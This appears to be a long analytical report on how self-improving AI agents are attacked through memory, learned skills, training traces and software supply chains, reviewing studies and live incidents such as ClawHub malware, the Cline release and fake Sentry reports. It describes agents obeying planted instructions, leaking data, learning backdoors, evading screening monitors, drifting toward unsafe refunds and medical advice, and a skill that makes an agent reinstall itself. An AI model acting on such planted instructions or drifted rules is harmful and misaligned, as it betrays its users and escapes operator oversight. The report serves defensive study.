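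Suppose an agent is looking for somewhere to print posters and reads on an outdated page that the town library closes at five on Thursdays. The library really closes at eight, but the agent makes a note of the earlier time. A month later someone asks it to arrange a book club at the library after work, so it rules out Thursday, picks Tuesday and records that the club meets on Tuesdays. Later still, it moves a choir rehearsal away from Tuesday because some of the singers are in the book club. Nobody involved in the rehearsal asked about library hours. Correcting the first note by then wouldn't undo much, because the club does now meet on Tuesdays, as the second note says.

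Agents differ in what *F* does. Some keep a rolling record and drop the oldest text when space runs out, so a false note should eventually disappear. Others put each item in a database and recall the ones that seem most similar to the current task. A false note can stay there indefinitely, but it has no effect until the agent recalls it. Many agents also rewrite their experience before storing it, as yoyo does when it condenses its conversations into lessons.

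### Twenty unrelated tasks

Yang and colleagues tested whether an attacker could use an agent's memory to keep influencing it. The attacker in their experiments could publish web pages but had no access to the model, the memory or the tools. (The MemTensor attackers, by contrast, tampered with the memory software itself.)

The agents ran on two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash. The researchers first gave them harmless tasks that led to a planted page, then 20 unrelated tasks from a collection of realistic web queries. They measured the share of those 20 tasks in which the agent carried out the attacker's command, for example by leaking data, and averaged the results over three runs.

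When the agent stored its raw history, the attack succeeded in about 77% of the later tasks. The rate fell to about 12% when the agent stored written reflections on its experience, and to roughly 3% to 15% when it stored refined lessons.

An agent that stores its raw history keeps planted text word for word. An agent that summarises must decide what is worth learning, and a long instruction unrelated to the task often looks like noise. But Yang and colleagues don't accept summarising as a defence, because the agent can still turn a malicious instruction into a permanent rule of its own.

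A low risk of harmful action per task also adds up. If every task carried an independent 15% risk, the chance of at least one harmful action in 20 tasks would be 96%. At 3%, it would still be 46%. The real risk is probably less evenly spread. An agent whose summary dropped the planted text would be safe from then on, while one whose summary kept it might go wrong repeatedly. An average rate wouldn't show this difference.

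Summarising may also protect less against false information than against commands, because a made-up result about the task's subject looks like something a good summary should keep. This experiment didn't test that.

Yang and colleagues measured their results, including the 77%, after repeated exposure, although they write of a single exposure becoming a lasting compromise. Agents with a rolling memory went through three rounds of tasks that led to the planted page. Agents with a database of 3,000 entries went through 300 rounds, which left about 240 copies of the planted text in the database. The paper also describes a single exposure compromising a medical assistant and a shopping assistant, but it gives no success rates for them. An agent that checks the same feed every few hours could plausibly meet the same page many times, but one that comes across it only once is probably at lower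 risk than these figures suggest.

The researchers also tried three defences that work through the agent's instructions. One repeated the user's task after the outside text, another warned the agent about manipulation, and the third marked the outside text and told the agent not to obey it. The attack still succeeded more than 60% of the time against each. Yang and colleagues argue that such defences don't cover memory, because the agent treats a stored instruction as part of its own trusted state. The third defence, for example, marked the web page but not the recalled memories.

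### Practice tasks from strangers

Besides facts, agents can store lessons about how to work. In *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied agents with two roles. A solver attempts practice tasks, and an evolver reads a record of the attempts and writes skills for the solver to use in future.

The attacker in this study can only submit practice tasks, each with an instruction and a supposedly correct answer. They can't edit the skills or the records, so they must rely on the agent to draw the wrong lesson from the tasks. yoyo is in a similar position to that agent when it works on strangers' issues and stores what it learned.

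The attacker wants the agent to learn a backdoor, a rule that stays dormant until a particular marker appears in a task. Lin and colleagues identify four conditions for this to work. The agent must learn the rule by writing it into a skill, load that skill when the marker appears, follow the rule, and thereby produce the intended effect. The chance of success is the product of four rates, each measured only among the cases that met the earlier conditions:

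P(success) = P(learned) × P(loaded) × P(followed) × P(effect)

A defender can stop the attack by bringing any one of these close to zero. The middle column of the table comes from failed attacks in the study. The checks in the last column are inferences from the four conditions, and the study didn't test them.

| Condition | How an attack failed | What a defender could check |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | The evolver wrote lessons about wrong answers and left out the planted rule | Each change to a skill before the agent starts using it |
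| Loaded | A skill contained the rule, but the solver loaded no skills | Which skills the agent loads for each task |
| Followed | The solver loaded the skill but answered normally | Actions that the task doesn't call for |
| Has an effect | – | Results of the same task with and without the skill |

The most useful place to check depends on the system. In one experiment, the agent learned the rule in only two of five practice rounds, but then loaded and followed it every time, so reviewing new skills would have been the best chance to stop that attack.

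Lin and colleagues first tried a simple method that adjusted the planted tasks according to whether the whole attack had worked. With the model GPT-OSS-120B, it succeeded in 28.8% of test tasks on average and failed completely in three of the eight combinations of self-improvement system and benchmark. With Kimi-K2.5, the simple method averaged 27.8%, while their own method averaged 79.6% across 12 combinations and never fell below 59.3%.

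Accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by only 1.1 percentage points on average, so an operator watching the agent's scores would have had little reason to worry. The attacker also didn't need to know which model the agent used. When the researchers prepared the planted tasks on a different model from the victim's, the attack still averaged 84.6% in the settings they tested.

These rates are for a harmless behaviour. The planted rule told the agent to copy a reference code from the task into its output, which safety training gives a model no reason to refuse. Making the agent answer incorrectly was harder. On questions about Wikipedia tables, the backdoor caused Kimi-K2.5 to give wrong answers to 80.0% of the questions it would otherwise have got right in one self-improvement system, but only 34.0% in another. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers tested only in the first system,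 was 54.1%.

The researchers added 20 planted tasks to 40 or 50 genuine ones, so the attacker wrote about 30% of the tasks the agent learned from. Fewer planted tasks generally worked less well. The attacker also knew the self-improvement method and had copies of the genuine tasks, which is realistic for an open-source agent that learns from public issues but less so for a company's private one. For the attack to work, the marker also has to appear in later tasks.

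Lin and colleagues tested no defence designed for this attack and left that to future work. One of the four systems, SkillOpt, already rejects any change to a skill that lowers its score on a separate set of tasks. The attack's success rate averaged 84% in SkillOpt, slightly higher than in the other three. The check detects lost accuracy, and a rule that has no effect unless its marker is present need not reduce accuracy.

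### Skills from a compromised model

An agent that writes its own skills both maintains and uses its dependencies. *SYNCHAIN* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens if the model behind such an agent is malicious from the start. The attacker trains a model to put harmful content into the skills it writes, then distributes the model. The agent saves one of these skills during a normal job and later loads it as its own trusted work.

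The attack helps show how long harmful content can last as an agent keeps updating its files and memory. It doesn't need a poisoned feed, so it isn't evidence that a stranger's post could start the same process.

Zhang and colleagues ran three agent programs, OpenClaw, Codex and Claude Code, on small open models they had compromised, not the models that normally power Codex and Claude Code. They used 30 chains of harmless tasks and counted an attack as successful only if the harm first occurred at the last task in the chain. Without any defence, the success rate was about 99% for one task, just over 80% for two, roughly a third for three, 7% for four and 1% for five.

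The researchers think the attack almost disappeared because agents summarise and shorten their memory between tasks, losing some of the harmful content each time. This fits the lower success rates that Yang and colleagues found with summaries. The agents also completed fewer of their tasks in longer chains, 87% in chains of two and 59% in chains of five, but this decline is too small to explain the result.

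The 1% success rate for five-task chains may understate the harm, because the study would count an attack as failed if the harm came too early. The 99% rate for a single task better represents an attacker who has no reason to wait.

Existing defences did little against that immediate version. A tool that vets skills left the attack's success rate at 94% to 97%, depending on the agent program. A second agent that audited the first left it at 88% to 93%, although it had reduced the success rates of two older attacks to between 17% and 33%. The auditor also increased the average running time from 104 seconds to 250. It was more useful against longer chains, reducing success to about 66% for two tasks and 23% for three.

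Agents can also turn other people's code into tools for later use. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular GitHub projects and asked agents to make reusable tools from them. The most cautious of six models refused only 7.3% of the time, but this rose to 69.0% when it was told to assess each project's safety first. Similarly, models misled by false documents could detect more than they checked for without a reminder.

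### Lessons that enter the weights

A person can read a memory file or a skill and delete a bad entry. This is much harder when an agent learns by changing its model's weights. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied agents that learn from traces, which are step-by-step records of what an agent saw and did. The study came from the business software company ServiceNow and research institutions in Montreal.

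In one study, researchers trained small open models to handle customer service for a simulated shop and to use websites. Poisoning 2% of the training traces made an agent leak confidential user information more than 80% of the time when a trigger appeared.

In that test the attacker supplied some of the traces. In another, the attacker influenced only the environment where a larger model collected them. The researchers planted instructions in a tool and in web pages, the larger model followed them, and the researchers then trained a smaller model on its traces. The customer service agent leaked data every time the trigger appeared when 5% of the traces were affected, and the web agent did so in about 92% of tasks when 2.3% were.

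This second test is closer to what might happen to a feed-driven agent, because the outsider only has to write something that an agent reads. But one model collected the traces and another learned from them, so the test doesn't show how a single agent would change over many rounds of learning from its own traces.

The poisoned agents also seemed to have improved. The customer service agent completed 43.8% of its tasks, compared with 22.6% before it was trained on the traces. Most of the gain therefore presumably came from the good traces, not the poison, but it could still reassure a developer who judged the training by its effect on the score.

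Two safety models used to screen the traces flagged poisoned ones about as often as clean ones, or less often. They also did little to stop the leaks when they monitored the finished agents. The harmful action was an ordinary request to an outside service, which looks suspicious only to someone who knows what the user wanted. General-purpose models had very uneven results when asked to judge the agents' actions. GPT-5 mini caught every attack on the web tasks without a false alarm, but in customer service it caught none and flagged 89% of the harmless cases.

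More training on clean data didn't reliably remove a backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues poisoned models, then trained them on thousands of clean examples. The attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time in the customer service tests and nearly always on the web tasks. An agent that picked up a backdoor by training on content from a feed might therefore keep it even if all its later training data were clean.

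Two later studies give further reasons not to rely on screening alone. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that a Claude model, given enough attempts, could write training data that passed a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production but still made a small research model misaligned. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that poisoned examples with little or no effect on their own can create a backdoor when a developer mixes them with clean examples of the same kind.

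### Drift without an attacker

*Your Agent May Misevolve* shows that an agent can also learn harmful lessons without an attacker. In one experiment, a coding agent worked through ordinary programming problems for three rounds and summarised them into strategies. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, but only 54.4% with the strategies in its context. Summarising had kept out most of the planted commands in Yang and colleagues' experiments, but here the summaries made the agent less safe.

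Another experiment followed a customer service agent through 100 simulated conversations and tested it after every ten. Its behaviour was stable until the test at conversation 60, when its safety fell sharply. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund request, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. Safety declined more gradually in models that changed through self-training.

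The researchers also gave seven leading models invented records of past work in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The models often repeated whatever had earned good feedback, even when it was bad for the user or the business. One medical agent reassured a patient with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. On average, the models acted unsafely in 71.8% of these cases, and never did so without the records. The researchers wrote the records to induce this mistake, so the rate doesn't indicate how often it would happen in normal use.

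Telling agents to treat memories as references rather than rules reduced the rate of unsafe responses in those cases to 51.4%. It also raised the coding agent's refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below its original level.

Drift makes attacks harder to recognise. An operator who sees an agent become too generous with refunds can't assume that someone has tampered with it, because one satisfied customer may have caused the change. An attacker who wanted that change could make the same request and leave the same rating, so the record of the conversation and the agent's new rule might look identical in both cases.

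The agent itself may have written an explicit instruction found in its memory, so the instruction isn't proof of an outside attack. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) cites a September 2026 report from OpenAI on "self-generated prompt injections" in compaction summaries, the condensed histories that let an agent continue when its context fills up.

The operator needs to know the cause to choose a remedy. After an attack, it makes sense to find the source, block it and look for other notes from it. After drift, there may be no source to block, and the agent will probably make the same mistake again unless someone changes how it learns from ratings. In the refund experiment, regular tests narrowed the search to ten conversations, while testing only at the beginning and end would have left 100 to examine.

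## Which attacks on agents and their add-ons have been seen in live use?

The experiments on memory and learning used agents that researchers had set up for the purpose. Outside the laboratory, criminals have used skills to steal passwords and keys, and security companies have tried their own attacks on real users' agents. News reports don't always distinguish these tests from criminal attacks, and at least two websites described one company's controlled tests as real attacks.

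Most of the figures come from companies that sell protection against the attacks they counted. The figures may still be right, but many are counts of skills or installs, which readers can mistake for counts of victims.

### Hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub

Criminals were distributing malware through OpenClaw's registry, ClawHub, by late January 2026. OpenSourceMalware, which tracks such threats, found 28 malicious skills published between 27 and 29 January, and another 386 between 31 January and 2 February. The skills posed as tools for trading cryptocurrency and stole wallet keys, exchange keys and browser passwords. All of them used the same server, so they may have come from one group.

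Koi (2026) scanned the registry and found 341 malicious skills at first, then 824 by 16 February. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites a higher estimate by Bitdefender for the first few weeks. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) describes ESET's later look at skills in many public repositories.

| Who counted | Malicious skills | Skills examined | Share |
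|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first count | 341 | 2,857 | 11.9% |
| Koi, 16 February | 824 | Over 10,700 | About 7.7% |
| Bitdefender, first weeks | – | – | About 17% |
| ESET, first half of 2026 | Over 3,000 | 900,000 | About 0.3% |

Koi's count more than doubled, but the registry grew even faster, so the malicious share fell. ESET's share is much lower, probably because its data covers far more than one newly popular registry. ESET also put more than 25,000 skills in a looser "suspicious" category. All three companies sell security products.

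None of these figures measures how many agents ran a malicious skill. They are also a poor guide to the number of attackers, since Unit 42 found that a single account had put the same malicious content into most of the skills it published. It isn't always clear whether the agent or its owner was tricked. OpenSourceMalware describes skills that persuaded users to run something harmful, while Unit 42 describes skills that instructed the agent to do it.

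### Five skills that stayed available

ClawHub responded in February by screening its skills with ClawScan and VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs. The registry blocks downloads of skills that they flag as malicious. Unit 42 studied ClawHub from February to May and found five malicious skills that it had not blocked.

Two of the skills posed as assistants for traders and installed password-stealing software on Macs. Both followed a pattern that researchers had already seen in more than 300 skills, but one still passed the registry's automatic audit. A third skill, which installed similar software, was still available to download in mid-May, although the security company JFrog had publicly described it in March.

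The fourth skill offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges to users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Before answering, the agent fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server, and it always recommended them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time. Many comparison websites also earn their money from commissions, so this skill is less clearly criminal than the others, though Unit 42 notes that earlier attacks had used the same web domain. Of the five skills, it also comes closest to influencing an agent's judgement, because the publisher shaped the agent's advice for its own profit.

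The fifth skill had agents pool their owners' cryptocurrency in a wallet that the skill's operator controlled. The operator would buy a new token cheaply before the agents got any, and outside buyers might then mistake the agents' activity for real demand. Unit 42 doesn't report how many agents joined or how much money anyone lost.

After Unit 42 reported the five skills, OpenClaw deleted them all and banned the accounts. On 1 June ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would help with screening too. The five skills show that the screening had gaps, but Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined or how many the scanners caught, so its findings can't be used to estimate how large the gaps were. Palo Alto Networks recommends several of its own products against these threats, including one from Koi, so the Koi and Unit 42 findings are now used to promote the same product.

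### Skills that turned malicious after six days

In July 2026 someone using the name Karli copied the source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, along with the helpful skills that came with it. Karli published the copy under a name that closely resembled the original. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs what happened on skills.sh, a registry run by the company Vercel:

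- On 5 July the registry first showed installs for the copied skills, which were identical to the real ones.
- On 6 July Karli added malicious code to the surrounding repository but left the skills alone.
- On 11 July Karli changed the skills' setup instructions so that agents would download and run a program that stole credentials. The skills were eighth on the registry's trending list that day.
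- On 2 August Vercel and GitHub removed everything Zenity had reported, within 12 hours of hearing about it.

The skills' content changed after approval. They had gained installs and a place in the rankings while they were harmless, and they kept both after the change.

By the time of the removal, the registry showed more than 1.7 million installs. Zenity stresses that this total adds up the counters of several related skills, that the counters don't represent unique users, and that it doesn't know the number of victims. The total may count the same installation several times. On 11 July the leading skill had 7,800 installs and the six listed skills had 46,600 in total, an average of nearly 7,800 each. The counts would be this close if most people installed the whole set at once and the registry counted each skill separately. If the 1.7 million also came from six skills, it would represent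 about 283,000 installations of the set, and one person or automated system could account for many of those. Zenity doesn't report whether any installs were fake, as they were in the two ClawHub tests.

Karli also published two packages on PyPI, where researchers spotted the first in under two hours and the second within an hour. Karli's skills stayed malicious for 22 days, even though they used the same web domain as the packages. PyPI has had years to attract people who watch it for malware, while registries of skills are new.

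Zenity (2026) announced these and other findings at the Black Hat security conference in August, together with a free tool that runs skills in an isolated environment to see what they do. It reported dozens of malicious skills. One gained more than 250,000 installs over several months and became one of a registry's 150 most popular skills before anyone noticed. Another included a command for the agent to change its standing instructions so that it would reinstall the skill if someone deleted it. Zenity sells security for agents, and The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* points out that the free tool also serves as a sales pitch.

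### AIR's harmless test skill

The security company AIR deliberately made a similar change, with a harmless result. Its skill, described in an AIR report on 22 June 2026, offered to design a web page with Stitch, a Google design tool. AIR proposed the skill to a GitHub repository with about 36,000 stars and 156 skills, and it was accepted within a few days. Anyone who checked the skill's stars would then have seen the repository's total, so AIR didn't need to buy any. AIR also advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

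The skill told agents to follow setup instructions on a website that looked like Google's but belonged to AIR. At first the site led to the real instructions. After many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced those instructions with a page that had the agent run a small program, which sent AIR the user's email address. Based on these messages, AIR counted about 26,000 agents reached.

In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) checked the story against the traces on GitHub, including the proposal, the review and the skill itself. The Hacker News (2026) also separates the claims that other evidence supports from those that depend on AIR.

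| Part of the story | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The repository accepted the skill | Public record on GitHub, which Hoppe examined |
| The skill sent agents to a site that wasn't Google's | The skill's text, which was still online on 23 September |
| Scanners could approve a dangerous skill | AIR's tests, and separate tests by the security company Trail of Bits |
| About 26,000 agents ran the program | AIR's count only |
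| Some of them belonged to corporate accounts | AIR's statement only |
| AIR could have taken full control of every agent | AIR's statement only |

AIR was about to launch its own marketplace of vetted skills, so it had a reason to make the danger look large. The 26,000 could also include repeat runs by the same people, if AIR counted messages rather than unique addresses.

The less dramatic parts of the story are enough to show the weakness. AIR ran the skill through scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and those built into skills.sh. They checked the skill's files but not the page it linked to, and all of them approved it. Hoppe found nothing malicious in the text. A careful author might write the same instructions for any new tool, to consult the latest documentation and handle the installation quietly, and only the web address was wrong. A human reviewer would have had to know Google's real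 address to notice, and even then the page would have looked fine on the day of the review.

Hoppe found the skill still in the repository three months after AIR had explained the trick used in the experiment. A separate catalogue, awesomeskills.dev, also lists the skill on its page *wshobson/brand-landingpage*, under the name of the repository's owner instead of AIR's. Someone who finds it there is even less likely to learn who wrote it.

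Karli edited the skills themselves, so a user who had pinned the 5 July version would have kept harmless instructions. Pinning wouldn't have helped in AIR's case, because AIR left its skill unchanged and edited a page elsewhere. The publisher of the financial advice skill could likewise edit the list of products without changing the skill. Some of the first ClawHub campaigns also kept the harmful part on outside pages that the attackers could update.

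AIR's experiment shows that agents will follow a skill's link to a page that has changed. But people chose to install the skill, many of them presumably because of an advert, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent looking for skills would have picked it.

### The Cline release

Cline is an open-source coding agent. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers set up another agent, based on Anthropic's Claude, to read and respond to every new issue on the project's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) acknowledges that the Claude-based agent could run commands, so an issue containing instructions for it could make it run a stranger's code.

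The agent could read the project's code and write to issues, but it couldn't publish a release. However, it shared temporary storage with the process that built Cline's nightly releases, and that process held the publishing credentials. Someone who controlled the agent could use the shared storage to get those credentials.

Security researcher Adnan Khan discovered this in late December and reported it privately to Cline on 1 January. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) lists three more attempts to reach the company, none of which got a useful answer. Khan published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes.

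By then someone else had probably used the same weakness. For *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) used an AI tool to search archived GitHub records and found an issue from 28 January that copied Khan's tests. Khan had run those tests on a public copy of the project, where Bargury believes the unknown person found them. Khan also saw suspicious failures in Cline's nightly releases between 31 January and 3 February.

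On 10 February an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to have working Cline credentials. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had replaced them all. But it had deleted the wrong npm credential and left the exposed one active. The page where staff checked their work didn't list that credential, so it showed no active ones.

At 11:26 UTC on 17 February, someone used the forgotten credential to publish a new version of Cline's command-line program. The only change was that it also installed OpenClaw. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* quotes StepSecurity, which sells monitoring for software releases, as saying it detected the bad version 14 minutes later. StepSecurity pointed out that someone had published it by hand, without the provenance record that normally came with Cline's releases. Cline published a corrected version about eight hours after the bad one.

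The program was downloaded about 4,000 times during those eight hours. The news site LWN passed on this figure under the headline *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), although the figure is for downloads rather than machines. The program normally had around 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 every eight hours, so the 4,000 were ordinary traffic, which usually includes automated systems and repeat downloads.

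The harm seems to have been small. Cline says that the release contained no malicious code and that its code editor extensions, which have millions of users, were never affected. Amazon's security scanner nevertheless classified the package as malicious, according to *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), an entry in OSV's public database of software vulnerabilities. Both descriptions are defensible. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, but it is also an agent that can act on a computer, and the users hadn't asked for it.

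It's also unclear whether this was a crime or a stunt. Bargury thinks the evidence fits a demonstration by a bug hunter, partly because the same account had tested a repository that the software company New Relic had set up for such testing. Bargury is Zenity's chief technology officer, so he too works for a company that sells agent security. The evidence linking the issue to the release is strong but incomplete. Khan wrote that the agent was the most obvious way in, but he couldn't tell whether the intruder had used it.

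The Cline case is the closest documented example of an attack on a feed-driven agent. The agent watched a public feed and handled every issue in turn, without anyone choosing which ones, so the intruder didn't need votes, stars or a reputation. The harm came from the connection between the agent's modest job and the project's most valuable credentials, and didn't depend on what the job was.

Cline later stopped sharing that storage with any process that handles credentials and began requiring staff to verify that they had replaced the right credentials. It also moved to releases that carry a provenance record and don't need a long-lived credential.

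### Tests reported as attacks

Developers use Sentry to collect error reports from their running programs. The credential needed to send a report is often public, so outsiders can send fake reports. In June 2026 the security company Tenet showed that coding agents sometimes follow instructions in such a report. If a developer asks an agent to fix the latest error, the agent may run a stranger's program on the developer's computer. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, agents did this even when told to ignore such instructions.

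Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) lists 2,388 organisations as exposed because Tenet found a working credential for each, but they may not all let agents read their error reports. Tenet also saw more than 100 agents act on its planted errors. The Hacker News (2026) adds that 85% of attempts succeeded in controlled tests on over 100 organisations.

Accounts differ on what the figure of 100 refers to. Tenet counts agents that acted, The Hacker News counts organisations that Tenet tested, and SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* counts companies whose agents ran the test code. If Tenet tested only slightly more than 100 organisations and 85% of attempts succeeded, fewer than 100 organisations may have been affected, some of them running several agents.

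Tenet had reported its own experiment, but other websites made much stronger claims. Enterprise DNA (2026) wrote that the attack had been "confirmed against 2,388 organisations", which counts every exposed organisation as a victim. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Agentjacking Exploits Sentry Logs to Hijack Claude Code, Cursor, and Codex* described an "active exploit campaign". Neither account gives evidence that criminals had used the method.

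Sentry acknowledged the problem and added a filter for some content, but declined to fix the underlying cause, which it called "technically not defensible". Its position is understandable, because an error report has to contain text from outside and Sentry can't control how a customer's agent reads it. Tenet released a tool to reduce the risk.

In Tenet's scenario, a developer asks for help with an error, so a person has some chance to look at it first. An agent that checked the error log by itself and picked the most urgent problem would read the planted report without that chance for review. The sender could also make the error look urgent. Tenet's published results concern agents that had been asked to help, so the attack's success rate against feed-driven agents is unknown.

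### No confirmed long con against a feed-driven agent

None of these attackers spent months doing useful work to win an agent's trust. Karli waited six days and relied on the reputation of a copied product. AIR needed a few days and an advert. In Cline's case, 20 days passed between the suspicious issue and the release, but the intruder seems to have had the credential for much of that time and did no useful work to get it.

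There seems to be no confirmed public case of a long con against a feed-driven agent. This finding is tentative because researchers might describe such a case as prompt injection, poisoning or an ordinary supply chain attack, which would make it easy to overlook.

The absence of public reports would be strong evidence against a long con only if one would probably have become public by now. If *d* is the chance of that and false reports are rare, the absence of reports multiplies the odds that a long con exists by 1 − *d*. A starting probability of 50% would fall to about 9% if *d* is 90%, but only to about 47% if *d* is 10%.

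The lower value seems more realistic, mainly because so little time has passed. Moltbook opened in January 2026, and yoyo started a month later. Jia Tan's first malicious release came almost 28 months after the first patch. An equally patient attacker who began working on Moltbook's agents in its first week wouldn't strike until about May 2028.

The attacker's aim also affects the chance of detection. Security companies now search registries for programs that steal passwords, so they would have a fair chance of finding a long con that ended with such a program. They would be much less likely to notice an attacker who only wanted an agent to favour certain topics, sources or products. The financial advice skill had that kind of aim, and Unit 42 could identify it because the skill's text included instructions on which links to use. A contributor who shaped an agent's priorities through months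 of good suggestions would leave no such instructions.

Attackers may also have had no reason to be patient. A long con takes a lot of work, and in 2026 a copied skill, a borrowed star count or a single issue was often enough. If it becomes harder to fool registries and agents quickly, the slower method will look more attractive.

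## Which software supply chain defences carry over to agents?

Many defences against software supply chain attacks also protect the software an agent runs on, but they do less to protect an agent that relies on what strangers write.

### Where the comparison holds and fails

An agent trusts its dependencies, and their dependencies in turn, much as ordinary software does. Developers and agents both treat popularity as a sign of quality, and both accept updates to things that somebody reviewed in an earlier version.

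Software defences carry over less well to facts and opinions. Many of them use a fingerprint, a short string that a function computes from a file. If a file's fingerprint matches that of the approved version, the two files are almost certainly identical, because nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint under a modern function. Approval of one copy therefore covers every identical copy. A matching fingerprint would also show that a dataset hadn't been altered since publication, but it wouldn't show that the survey behind the data took place, because invented figures have a valid fingerprint too.

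Agents also often act before anyone checks what they are doing. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, reports an estimate by Bloom Security that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical work computer and close to 350 on a developer's, not counting the packages' dependencies. Bloom sells protection against such risks, and its data come from dozens of organisations that may not be typical.

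An agent's output can also come back to it as input. *SoK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, February 2026), a survey of the supply chains that agents use while running, contrasts this with ordinary software, whose developers declare and check its dependencies before it runs. An agent picks up documents and tools while running, so nobody can list them all in advance. The survey gives the example of an AI travel agent that searches for hotels in Berlin, reads on a blog that an outside service offers a discount, and installs a library the blog suggests.

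The travel agent might then post a tip about the discount on a shared wiki. Other agents may repeat the tip, and the first agent may later find their posts and take them as confirmation. The agent would then be one of its own suppliers, and most software defences have no category for that. Yang and colleagues warn about such loops, but they rely mainly on argument and laboratory demonstrations, such as one in which email assistants passed malicious text to one another. They don't measure how often these loops occur in live use.

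Speed and volume can also help defenders. Reviewing 350 installs a month at ten minutes each would take a person about 58 hours. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, report that a scanner took about 3.5 seconds per skill. At that rate, 350 skills would take about 20 minutes. Automated checks also reach material that people ignore. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, studied 65,175 skills on ClawHub and found that each of three scanners gave a usable result for at least 97% of them, while only 1.72% had any user comments. An agent could in principle read every line of every update, which almost no developer does. How much this helps depends on how accurate the checks are.

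### Signatures and build records

A digital signature shows that whoever controls a certain key or account approved a file, and that nobody has changed the file since. Developers traditionally kept a signing key for years, which gave thieves more time to steal it. Sigstore, a free signing service, instead has developers log in with an existing account, then issues a key that expires quickly. It records each signature in a searchable public log.

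SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for recording how someone built a program. The record includes who ran the build, the instructions and settings they used, and the fingerprints of the dependencies (Enyedi, 2026, *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*). Such records could have made the XZ attack harder, because a rule that accepted only packages built from the public repository would have forced Jia Tan to put the whole backdoor there, where reviewers could see it.

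A missing build record can also be a warning when a package normally has one, as with the unauthorised Cline release. But it means little for a package that never had one. According to npm's documentation, the registry produces no build records for packages from private repositories or those published through CircleCI, a build service it supports.

Neither tool shows a user whether the approved code is safe. SolarWinds and LiteLLM both put genuine signatures on malicious releases. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* reports on a US government meeting where participants discussed rules under which suppliers vouch for their own development process. They remarked that a sound process can still produce unsafe software.

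How much signing helps protect an agent's feeds depends on whether the attacker is pretending to be someone else. A signature on a GitHub issue would add little, because GitHub already shows which account wrote it, and the account may belong to anyone. A signed link between a scientific paper and its dataset would be more useful. It could have corrected the agent that mistook an altered dataset for the one a peer-reviewed paper cited.

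### npm trusted a name that could change hands

npm made Trusted Publishing generally available in July 2025 to reduce the damage from stolen credentials. A maintainer names the GitHub repository and the automated procedure that may publish a package. When the procedure runs, GitHub issues a signed statement of its identity, and npm exchanges this for a credential that expires within minutes. npm also attaches a provenance record to most of these releases. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) promised that npm would "only accept publishes from the specific workflow you've authorized".

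npm identified the repository only by its name, even though the signed statement also included the permanent number that GitHub gives each repository. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, someone else could take the old name and publish the package. Golan Myers, a researcher at Bloom, described the flaw. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) adds that it affected only arrangements under which nobody had yet published a version.

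Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages with a combined total of over a million downloads a month, an average of several hundred each. It demonstrated the takeover on a package of its own. The resulting release carried a valid provenance record that correctly named its source repository. That repository now belonged to someone else, but the maintainer had once used its name, so a user who checked the name would probably have been reassured.

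Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June 2026, and GitHub confirmed it three days later. GitHub announced a fix on 2 October, 118 days after the report. Bloom says its last six messages to GitHub, sent after 8 July, got no reply. In April, before Bloom's report, GitHub (2026) had already announced that the identity statements its build system sends to cloud services would include permanent numbers, because a new owner of an old name might otherwise get into the previous owner's cloud account.

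npm's documentation now gives a new publishing arrangement two days to produce its first release. That release ties the arrangement to the repository's "immutable identity", and an arrangement that misses the deadline expires. The documentation explains the rule but doesn't mention the flaw. According to Zorz, GitHub's statement left open whether npm had also tied older arrangements to permanent numbers, and Myers said nobody knows whether an attacker used the flaw.

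*npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that Bloom blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages. So agents do come across such packages, though an exposed package isn't necessarily malicious.

A provenance record can also contain signs of an attack that nobody notices. Proulx (2026), who works for a security vendor, examined malicious npm packages published under Red Hat's name. They had valid SLSA provenance, and Trusted Publishing accepted them. The provenance correctly listed their source as a temporary branch, not the protected main branch, but no one checked. An agent could check this for every package it installs if its operator specified which repository and branch to expect.

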